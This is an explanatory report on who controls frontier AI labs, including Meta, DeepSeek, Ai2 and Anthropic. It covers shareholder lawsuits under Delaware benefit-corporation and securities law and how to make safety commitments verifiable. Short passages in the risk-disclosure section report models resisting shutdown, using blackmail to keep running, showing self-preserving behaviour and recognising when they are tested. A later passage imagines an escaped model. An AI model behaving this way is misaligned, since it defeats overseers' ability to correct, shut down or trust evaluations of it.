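Meta's board could legally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could replace the board. According to the governance data service Boardroom Alpha, management argues that this structure lets the company plan for the long term, and that a lead independent director and independent committees supervise management. Those directors can advise and object, but Zuckerberg could replace them too.

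Advertising profits may no longer cover Meta's plans for AI. Rijo expects the company to need hundreds of billions in outside capital very soon (*Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, 2026). In October 2026, companies belonging to Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, approved the creation of non-voting Class C shares. These companies held 56.1% of the votes, so their written consent was enough. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) lists raising capital as one purpose of the new shares. Each shareholder is to receive one Class C share for every share they already own, once the change takes effect in January 2027.

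Zuckerberg doesn't seem to need Class C shares to keep his voting majority while Meta raises money. The filing's figures imply about 5.63 billion votes in total, of which Zuckerberg has 60.6%, or about 3.41 billion, and everyone else has about 2.22 billion. Meta could therefore sell about 1.19 billion new Class A shares before he lost his majority. At a hypothetical $600 a share, that would raise more than $700 billion.

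The new shares would help Zuckerberg more if he sold them. If they trade at about the same price as the others, he could sell all the Class C shares he receives, which would cut his economic stake from 14% to 7% and leave him with all his votes. He could use the proceeds to pay a wealth tax (Dina 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). A committee of independent directors unanimously recommended the plan, but union pension funds and other shareholders have sued in Delaware to stop it, which they say would let him sell billions of dollars in shares while securing his control (Law360, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*).

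Like Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg could delay or release a dangerous model, and investors could not stop him. A smaller economic stake would reduce both his gain from a profitable release and his loss from a disastrous one.

### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. Because High-Flyer funded it, DeepSeek had no outside investors for its first three years.

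DeepSeek's reported training costs made reaching the frontier look cheap. In its technical report on the V3 model (2024), DeepSeek put the total at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in the report that this total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff. Buying the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used would cost more than $60 million at a hypothetical $30,000 each. MiniMax and Z.ai spent 12% to 23% of their research compute on final training runs. If the same was true of V3, its research compute cost roughly $25 million to $45 million in total.

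A successful hedge fund can afford that, but large data centres cost far more. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself. Most investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and they have no votes and can't sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

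Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026) reports that a Chinese government AI fund invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek, kept its votes and accepted no restriction on selling its stake. The technology company Tencent invested about ten times as much but got no votes. The fund's stake was only about 0.3% of DeepSeek, too small for its votes to decide anything, but a government has other ways to influence a company on its territory. Reuters could not independently verify the terms, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

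DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan or so that autumn. The new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a single partnership, according to company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). They include the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom. These investors have no votes either, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026).

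Liang owns 99% of a firm that holds 0.0001% of that partnership. The general partner of a limited partnership makes its decisions no matter how little it has invested, so Liang's firm presumably casts the partnership's votes. Liang also has his own stake of 67.4%, according to registry filings cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Adding the partnership's votes would give him nearly 85% of the total.

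DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run and test them, but it does not publish its training data. It has continued to release models since taking outside money, including V4.1 Flash in September 2026. That release caused shares in MiniMax and Z.ai to fall, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. DeepSeek still has far less money than Anthropic and OpenAI, which have each raised more than $100 billion.

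### Donors and public money

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to an Ai2 project, on the understanding that it would build fully open models for scientists. By comparison, Anthropic now spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about a day and a half.

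Ai2 publishes almost everything about its OLMo language models, including weights, training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. If researchers suspect that OLMo did well on a test because it had seen the questions, they can search the training data for those questions. Nobody outside DeepSeek can do this for V3, and outsiders can usually study Google's Gemini models only by using them.

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the Apertus language models in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The programme behind them started with about 20 million Swiss francs in grants and more than 10 million chip-hours on a public supercomputer. The developers aimed to comply with Swiss data protection and copyright law and with the EU's AI Act. They left out data from websites whose owners had opted out, even if the owners did so after the data had been collected.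 They published the weights, the code and the scripts needed to rebuild the training data.

Both projects are far from the frontier in scale. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

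$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Assuming 25% utilisation, training Apertus took about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. Grok 4 took about 35 times as many chip-hours in 2025. The largest OLMo 3 model, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, so it needed less than a fifth of Apertus's computation.

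LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is trying to develop an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could check the actions of other systems. It doesn't need a commercial product because its donors wanted research into safer designs. However, its starting budget wouldn't pay for the final training run of a frontier model. For now, outsiders can judge it mainly by its research papers.

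Donors can influence a lab too, even without a vote on its board. A foundation that pays for most of a nonprofit's work, for example, can decline to renew its grant. Donors can also give less than expected, as happened at OpenAI after its founders announced $1 billion in commitments.

### What the cases have in common

| Developer | Who can dismiss the leadership | What outsiders can check | Where more money would come from |
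|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive | The British company's accounts, released products | Alphabet |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through the board | Company accounts, the weights of some models | Profits and non-voting shares |
| DeepSeek | Liang | Weights and technical papers | Investors mostly without votes, possibly a listing in 2027 |
| Ai2 | Its board | Weights, data, code and logs | Donors and research grants |
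| Apertus | The universities and the public bodies above them | Weights, code and scripts for the data | Public budgets |
| LawZero | Its board | Research papers | Donors |

A lab can be hard to hold to account even when it has no outside investors. DeepSeek had none for three years, and during that time nobody outside the company could dismiss Liang or see why he released a model. Google DeepMind's only shareholder refused to give it a separate structure. Meta does have outside investors, but they have too few votes to be the reason it is hard to hold to account.

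Investors may still weaken accountability. Ai2 and Apertus give outsiders much more evidence than the commercial labs do, perhaps partly because they have no investors. But they are also much smaller, so they have fewer trade secrets to protect and their models are less dangerous to publish. Labs that want to publish everything may also seek out funders who want the same. OpenAI's history can't be used to separate these explanations, because the company took on investors and grew enormously in the same years.

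DeepSeek offers slightly better evidence, since Liang kept control while the source of the money changed. Outside money did not immediately stop DeepSeek from publishing weights. But only a few months have passed, and the only outside investor known to have votes, the state fund, holds too few to change the policy. Comparing Ai2 with investor-funded companies of about the same size would be more informative, because size could not explain the differences between them.

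Openness also gives outsiders evidence about a model but no power to act on it. A researcher who finds a dangerous ability in an open model cannot make the developer withdraw it, and withdrawal would achieve little once other people have copied the weights. Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's safeguards.

### Public ownership

The economic argument for changing who owns AI goes beyond the conduct of particular investors. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that competition, profit and speed push developers away from safety, and that an economy built around endless growth will tend to produce AI that pursues growth. They propose governing AI jointly as a commons and favouring tools over systems that act on their own.

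A publicly owned lab would have no shareholders who would lose money if it delayed a model. Its managers would answer to ministers, who answer to a legislature and eventually to voters. A public auditor could demand its records. A patient whose hospital lost its computers in an AI-assisted attack would at least have a representative in the legislature entitled to ask questions. Several countries could share the cost, as they do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

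But removing shareholders would not end competition, because governments also race one another for military advantage and prestige. They can also keep what they build secret on grounds of national security. O'Neill and colleagues make a stronger case that private ownership causes problems than that a state would behave better.

The danger of state control is real. Anthropic could refuse when the US Department of Defense wanted it to drop restrictions on its models, but managers of a government lab might have had no choice. A legislature could protect those managers with fixed terms and a purpose written into law, as many countries protect their central banks. But this would also give voters less control over the managers, and voter control was much of the reason for public ownership. A nonprofit would avoid direct state control, but OpenAI's nonprofit had to give up some of its power so that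 OpenAI could attract enough capital.

The cost of a frontier lab is a serious obstacle for most countries. CERN's budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. The United States, China or a large group of countries could afford a frontier lab, but they would have to keep paying for it through changes of government.

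Public bodies also tend to hire and buy slowly, and they rarely match private labs' pay. Slower decisions could help when a lab is considering whether to release a model, but they are dangerous when a model has escaped and someone must shut it down within the hour. A public lab could require several approvals for a release but let any senior safety officer order an emergency stop.

Private labs would be harder to deal with. Unless governments bought or restricted them, they would keep building frontier systems alongside the public lab. If the public lab waited until it was confident in its safeguards, it might fall behind, and the ministers responsible for it would face pressure to speed up even though it had no shareholders.

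## What shareholders can enforce in court

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law, and Anthropic is now listed on the Nasdaq. Delaware's PBC statute lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. Federal securities law makes companies liable for misleading people who buy their shares. Someone who owns no shares cannot sue under either law, even if a company's model has injured them.

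### The duty to balance

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct and the company's stated public benefit.

The statute doesn't set weights for these interests. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) point out in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that Delaware law permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed the directors. The board may also put purpose first. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other groups only as far as this helps shareholders financially, so a PBC's directors have a better defence than those directors would if they delay a profitable model.

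In either case, a director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not usually count as a conflict of interest by itself. An Anthropic founder could therefore vote for a release that added billions to his wealth and still count as disinterested.

Delaware lets companies shield directors from paying damages, except for misconduct such as disloyalty or bad faith. If a PBC director has no conflict of interest, failing to balance competing interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. A plaintiff who won would therefore be more likely to get a court order than money from the directors.

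At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about the results, and an assessment. But the board chooses the objectives and standards itself, and the law requires no independent audit, as CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains. If the board's objective were to "promote a culture of safety," it could report almost anything, whereas an objective of testing every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks would require it to report how many it had tested.

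### Who can sue

Shareholders who want to enforce the balancing duty must own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. With *N* shares outstanding at a price of *P* dollars, they need

$$\min\left(0.02\,N,\ \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{P}\right)$$

At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a $2 million stake is 24,097 shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values all outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at that price, so a 2% stake would have cost about $22 billion. By listing, Anthropic lowered the threshold by a factor of about 11,000.

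OpenAI is still unlisted, so its shareholders must hold the full 2% to sue. At its November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is about $25 billion, a threshold only a few holders, such as Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, can meet. State attorneys general can act for the public in OpenAI's case, but only because a charity controls the company.

Small investors can pool their holdings to meet the $2 million test for suing Anthropic, which applies on the day they file. At the offer price of $83, 241 people with 100 shares each would qualify. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports an opening price of $111.50, at which 17,938 shares would have been enough. If a disaster cut the price to half the offer price, a group would need 48,193 shares, so one that had barely enough before could lose its right to sue when it had most reason to.

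The threshold used to apply only to derivative suits, as the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) shows. In these suits, shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The current threshold covers every kind of suit to enforce the balancing duty, so a smaller shareholder can't avoid it by suing individually. Derivative plaintiffs must also generally have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so a campaign group usually can't buy shares after a scandal and then bring a derivative suit over it.

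Charities might be the most promising plaintiffs. Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, and a charity that received 24,100 of them would meet the threshold to sue. It would also have less reason than most investors to care about the share price. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can't meet the threshold with its single share, which carries no claim on profits.

### What a plaintiff would have to prove

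No shareholder appears to have won a suit over a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) failure to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected by its conduct, and its stated public benefit. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco identify a ruling of 29 July 2026 as the first on the duties of PBC directors (*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). The plaintiffs in that case, whose complaints were mainly financial, lost.

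The company was MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) reports that MPower needed cash quickly in early 2025 to meet the terms of its loans. Two funds that were already lenders and shareholders offered $20 million on terms that would let them convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each. MPower had sold shares at $15.50 in 2021. Full conversion would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to about 85%.

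Holders of more than half the shares objected to the deal and demanded a vote, which the chief executive and the company's lawyers also recommended. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without a vote. Holders of about 30% then sued, and Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case before evidence gathering began.

Cook held that the plaintiffs had to present facts suggesting that the directors fell outside the statute's protection. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They argued that it had not looked hard enough for better offers, but their complaint did not address what the committee knew about the company's mission or the people its decisions affected. They also did not try to show that no sensible person could approve the decision. Cook treated that standard as equivalent to waste, where a company gets essentially nothing for what it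 gives up.

The test for waste would be very hard to meet after a reckless release, because a dangerous model that brings in $1 billion is not waste in the legal sense. A plaintiff would therefore probably have to base the case on the directors' lack of independence or on what they knew.

If managers at a lab skipped a cyberattack test and told the board, the law would probably protect directors who heard from experts but released the model anyway to keep up with a rival. A plaintiff would have a better case if the directors knew the test existed and never asked about the results. Even then, Cook suggested that the plaintiff might have to show that directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Read literally, this means a plaintiff who proved that the board ignored public safety would still lose if the board had studied the profits carefully. Cook didn't have to settle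 the point, and another judge might read the statute differently.

The plaintiff would also need evidence from inside the company. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain corporate records, including board minutes, and Cook noted twice that the MPower plaintiffs had not tried this. Minutes could show whether any director asked about the missing test.

If managers never brought an issue to the board, there may be no board decision to challenge. Shareholders can still bring an ordinary claim that directors failed in bad faith to oversee the company, which has no minimum shareholding of 2% or $2 million. In 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed such a claim to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Its board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. Anthropic's board has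 a safety and risk committee, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that the directors knowingly ignored warnings.

The MPower ruling may do more to protect cautious directors than to punish careless ones. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that price is not the sole aim of PBC directors. Anthropic's board could therefore reject a higher bid from a buyer it considered reckless. But the same protection helped MPower's directors give two lenders an option on most of the company despite objections from holders of most of its shares.

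### How xAI gave up its status

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to Nevada records, xAI had ended this status by 9 May 2024. Musk also sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its mission.

xAI apparently didn't announce the change, and outsiders were slow to notice. In December 2024 Mondaq's *From Algorithms To Altruism* still described it as a benefit corporation and wondered whether investors in its new $5 billion funding round had overlooked the risks of that structure. By then there was nothing left to overlook. A commitment of this kind offers little protection if the people in control can quietly remove it.

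Delaware has also made it easier for a PBC to convert into an ordinary company. Until 2020 its statute required a supermajority of shareholders to approve the conversion, but Gibson Dunn notes that Delaware has since removed this requirement. Unless Anthropic's certificate requires more, approval by its board and by its founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes, would be enough to convert the company. OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to change its mission.

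### False statements to investors

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if an S-1 contained a false statement of an important fact or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, according to International Business Times, which gave many people besides its own lawyers a reason to ask for evidence for its claims.

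Suppose a company had falsely claimed in its S-1 to test every model for cyberattack risk, and its shares fell from $83 to $50 after the truth came out. A buyer who paid the $83 offer price could claim up to $33 a share. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day of trading could also claim no more than $33, because the law doesn't count any amount paid above the offer price. The company would owe less if it proved that something else had caused part of the fall.

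Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about the software company Slack. A fund that bought directly from the underwriters can show this easily, but it is much harder for people who buy on the exchange, where shares from the offering mix with existing ones. Anthropic's offering covered 980 million shares, but existing holders could sell about 3.6 billion more before the main restrictions on sales ended, according to The Tech Portal.

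Investors can also sue over false statements outside the S-1, including those in blog posts and safety reports. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, they must show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth, that they relied on it, and that they lost money because of it. The rule applies to unlisted companies too, but a listed company has far more buyers who might sue.

### Statements too vague to be false

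A shareholder suing over a company's statement needs one that evidence can contradict. Anthropic's founders described the company to investors as "a deeply values-driven organization", and courts usually dismiss language like this as sales talk. By contrast, Anthropic said in October that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. Records from that week could confirm or contradict that figure.

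The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a statement of opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion, or omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. If a lab told investors that it believed its safeguards were adequate just after its own security team had reported the opposite, the investors might have a case. But if experts inside the lab honestly disagreed about the safeguards, the lab probably wouldn't be liable for the statement.

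Promises about the future are harder to enforce. When Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over safety, he gave no standard by which a court could decide that the company had moved too soon. Missing a target doesn't by itself prove that a company lied about it, so plaintiffs must usually show that the company never intended to meet the target or already knew that it couldn't.

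In 1995, Congress gave listed companies extra protection for forecasts. They can avoid liability in private lawsuits if they attach meaningful warnings or if the plaintiff fails to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This safe harbour does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic couldn't rely on it for forecasts in its S-1. It could still use an older doctrine developed by judges, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. Forecasts in its later quarterly reports will normally have both protections.

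### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave them 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warned that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail to keep running, and that flaws in its current models could pass into new ones they help build (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said it might be unable to insure against the damages from a catastrophe. Shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they paid for their shares, so without insurance, the people harmed would have to rely on Anthropic's own assets, which might not be enough.

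Anthropic's disclosure about testing is more useful to outsiders. In a draft of its S-1, described in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company acknowledged that models may realise when it is evaluating them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Customers and regulators who read that a model passed its safety tests therefore have a reason, from the developer itself, to be cautious about the result.

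These warnings also protect Anthropic. If a model caused a disaster and the shares fell by half, investors would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the danger. *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, an article in the Greek outlet newmoney, reports that Anthropic also listed drift from its mission as a business risk, with competitive pressure, departures of senior staff and rapid growth as possible causes. If the company did drift, investors would have the same difficulty claiming that they hadn't been warned.

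A warning protects a company much less if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused that data. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue a claim over this, and the Supreme Court left the ruling in place the next year. Anthropic has probably avoided this mistake with shutdown resistance, because it reportedly told investors that some of its models had already shown self-preserving behaviour.

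Zvi Mowshowitz complains in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. A reader would learn little about how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But a company has a legal reason to name every serious risk, and much less reason to publish a probability that plaintiffs could later compare with internal estimates.

Anthropic's candour in its risk factors may also hurt it in lawsuits not brought by shareholders. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued it and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Their case does not depend on shareholder law. The groups could try to use the risk factors as evidence that Anthropic knew of the danger, though knowing that a whole technology is risky is different from knowing that a particular model is.

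### Enforcement by the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring its own cases without showing that any investor lost money. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. They paid $400,000 between them.

In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold AI for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that its product eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people were still handling most orders. Three months later the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. It alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases, when workers were completing them by hand.

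In each of these cases, investigators could compare a claim with what the product did. They could similarly check a false claim that a lab had run a particular safety test. The SEC would find it much harder to challenge a claim that a model was "safe", because experts disagree about what would prove that. The SEC also needs to learn that a claim may be false, probably from an employee.

### Shareholder proposals

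Shareholders who don't want to sue can ask for a vote at the annual meeting. Most such proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore even one that passes. Several at large technology companies have asked for reports on AI:

| Company | Meeting | Subject of the report | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | Misinformation | about 21% |
| Apple | February 2024 | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | about 38% |
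| Meta | May 2024 | Misinformation | about 17% |
| Netflix | June 2024 | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | about 43% |
| Microsoft | December 2024 | Sources of training data | about 36% |

None of the proposals passed. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, so the totals understate support among other shareholders. If he voted against the 2024 proposal, roughly 43% of the other votes were in favour.

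The founders' 50.1% of the vote at Anthropic also applies to shareholder proposals, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Their own Class A shares bring their total to about 61% of the votes, similar to Zuckerberg's share. If a proposal won the same share of the remaining votes as Apple's did overall, the official result would be about 15% in favour. Such a vote could still embarrass Anthropic or show it what its investors think, but it couldn't force the founders to do anything.

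These proposals also asked companies for information rather than changes to when or how they release models. The economists Hart and Zingales, who described amoral drift, wanted shareholders to vote on trade-offs between profit and harm. At Anthropic, those votes would mostly reflect the founders' opinions.

### Does listing make a lab more accountable?

Anthropic's listing made it more accountable to investors, who can now sue over the balancing duty with as little as $2 million in shares. Journalists and rivals can also use the S-1 to challenge what the company says elsewhere.

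Investors recover money for their own losses, which may have little to do with the harm a model causes. If a lab skips a test and its model helps criminals shut down a hospital, the share price may hardly move, leaving investors with no loss to claim. The price might even rise if skipping the test let the lab release its model before a competitor. When a securities case does succeed, the company usually pays investors who bought at an inflated price, so its current shareholders bear much of the cost and the hospital's patients get nothing.

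The threat of these suits could still prevent some harm. Executives who have to defend a statement under oath may check it first, and a lab that promises investors a specific test has a reason to run it. However, the law generally doesn't require a lab to make specific safety promises. Anthropic's S-1 gives no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times. A wrong figure could have made Anthropic liable. Careful lawyers will therefore tend to prefer vague language about safety, which gives outsiders less to check.

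## What makes a commitment verifiable

A verifiable commitment is stated so that someone other than the developer can establish from evidence whether the developer kept it. A developer that makes one gives up the protection of vague safety statements, which suit a developer that expects lawsuits because they are hard to prove false.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. One example is a developer's claim that it followed its published rules on handling data, because an outsider with the access logs could find a violation. Almost any record would be compatible with a claim that the developer acts in society's interests, so that claim isn't verifiable.

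### The parts of a commitment

Suppose a developer promises to test its models for their ability to help with cyberattacks. Outsiders can hold it to the promise only if the promise has eight parts. The table gives an example of each part and what the developer could do if that part were missing.

| Part | Example | What the developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named actor | The chief executive | Blame a subsidiary or a manager who has left |
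| Observable act or limit | Run a published set of cyberattack tests | Count an informal look as a test |
| Measure and denominator | All models that any customer can use, including updates | Leave out models it calls previews |
| Date | At least 14 days before release | Run the tests after release |
| Evidence | Complete test logs | Offer a summary it wrote itself |
| Checker with access | An outside evaluator who can read the logs and repeat the tests | Choose which logs anyone sees |
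| Consequence | Withdraw the model until the tests are complete | Apologise and carry on |
| Rule for changing it | 90 days' public notice, and no changes for models already in training | Rewrite the promise a week before launch |

The denominator is easy to overlook. A developer that reports testing 40 models may have released 40 or 60.

A promise is barely a commitment if the developer can change it whenever it likes, as xAI did with its benefit corporation status. But a ban on all changes would be unwise, because tests go out of date and developers have to update safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as new dangers appear. A notice period before any change gives critics time to object and makes it harder for a developer to rewrite a promise just because a launch is near.

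The evidence also has to cover the whole promise. Brundage and colleagues (2020) describe a method from aviation and nuclear safety in which engineers break a broad claim into narrower ones and attach evidence to each. For the claim "we tested every model we released", a test log would show that the tests ran, but not that the list of models was complete or that the company released the same version it tested. Brundage and colleagues also warn that making a claim verifiable doesn't ensure that anyone will verify it.

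### Why promises fail under financial pressure

A developer that considers only its own interests keeps a promise when

$$C < qP + R$$

*C* is the cost of keeping the promise, *q* is the chance that someone detects a breach, *P* is the penalty for a detected breach, and *R* is the reputation the developer expects to lose by breaking the promise. Clear measures, good evidence and a checker with access raise *q*. The agreed consequence sets *P*.

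Financial pressure raises *C*, sometimes within days, while the other terms stay roughly the same as when the developer made the promise. The table shows this with hypothetical amounts in millions of dollars.

| Situation | *C* | *q* | *P* | *R* | *qP* + *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet year | 200 | 0.3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | Kept |
| A rival launches first | 600 | 0.3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | Broken |
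| The same, with much better checking | 600 | 0.9 | 500 | 100 | 550 | Broken |
| The same, with a larger penalty | 600 | 0.3 | 2,000 | 100 | 700 | Kept |
| The same, with more reputation at stake | 600 | 0.3 | 500 | 500 | 650 | Kept |
| Certain detection but no penalty | 600 | 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Broken |

A developer could make the promise sincerely in the quiet year and still break it when the rival launches. Better checking alone would not be enough, because the inequality requires *q*, the chance of detection, to exceed (*C* − *R*)/*P*, which is (600 − 100)/500, or 1. Even certain detection would only make the developer indifferent between keeping the promise and breaking it. With a penalty of $2 billion, any chance of detection above one in four would be enough.

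Many voluntary safety promises have no stated penalty, so they depend almost entirely on the developer's concern for its reputation. Some of the reputational harm from breaking one occurs only if outsiders find out, because customers and journalists can't react to a breach they never hear about. Employees may know about the breach anyway, and some may leave over it.

A stock market listing can increase both the loss from breaking a promise and the loss from keeping it. Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. If news of a broken promise took 1% off the share price, shareholders would lose $18 billion, more than the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. They would lose just as much if a delay needed to keep the promise disappointed investors and the price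 fell by 1%.

The inequality treats the developer as one person, although a fine on the company may hardly affect the manager who skipped the test. Naming a responsible person helps only if that person's job or pay is also at risk. The inequality also leaves out people who keep promises because they think it is right. For them *C* is effectively lower, but outsiders can't easily tell how much lower until the cost is high. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said similarly of Anthropic's public benefit status that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly (HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*).

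### "20% of compute for safety"

OpenAI made a pledge of roughly this kind in 2023. It sounds precise because it contains a number. Take a hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips that makes the promise for the next 90 days:

$$100{,}000 \times 24 \times 90 = 216 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

The developer owes safety work 20% of that, or 43.2 million chip-hours. At the end of the period its logs show the following use:

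- 10 million chip-hours on research into understanding and controlling models
- 14 million on testing models for dangerous abilities
- 20 million on training models to refuse harmful requests
- 64 million on other research and training
- 108 million on serving customers

Whether the developer kept its promise depends on what counts as safety work and whether "compute" includes the chips that serve customers.

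| What counts as safety work | Share of all compute | Share excluding customer use |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| Research and testing | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Research, testing and refusal training | 20.4% | 40.7% |

The developer could truthfully publish any of these six figures. Refusal training is probably the hardest item to classify. It prevents some harm, but the developer would have to do much of it anyway to sell its product to businesses. A promise meant to increase safety work should therefore exclude it or set a separate target for it.

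The total can also change during the period. If the developer adds another 100,000 chips after 45 days, its total rises to 324 million chip-hours, 20% of which is 64.8 million. If it promised 20% of the chips it had on the first day, it still owes only 43.2 million, or 13.3% of the new total.

Chips differ in speed too. Suppose 20,000 of the original 100,000 chips run at a third of the speed of the rest. A developer that gave its safety teams those 20,000 chips and no others would meet the 20% target in chip-hours but provide only 7.7% of its computing capacity. Counting operations would fix this, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an 8-bit calculation needs different hardware resources from a 64-bit one, and that developers had no standard method for reporting compute. The developer could instead promise a share of chip-hours weighted by each chip's peak speed at one stated precision.

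Timing also matters, because the developer could give safety research nothing for 72 days and then every chip for the last 18. That adds up to exactly 43.2 million chip-hours, but researchers would have trouble using them well. A weekly minimum would prevent this.

Anthropic stated that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July. This statement includes some of what a verifiable commitment needs, since it specifies a period and a denominator that excludes compute used to serve customers. But one week can't establish the share for the year, and outsiders would need Anthropic's list of what it counted as safety work to compare the figure with another lab's.

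A checker would not have to read 216 million entries to test the 20% claim. The developer would first close its logs so that it could no longer edit them. The checker would then draw chip-hours at random, look at the job that was running in each, and decide whether it was safety work. With *n* draws and a true share *p*, the standard error of the estimate is

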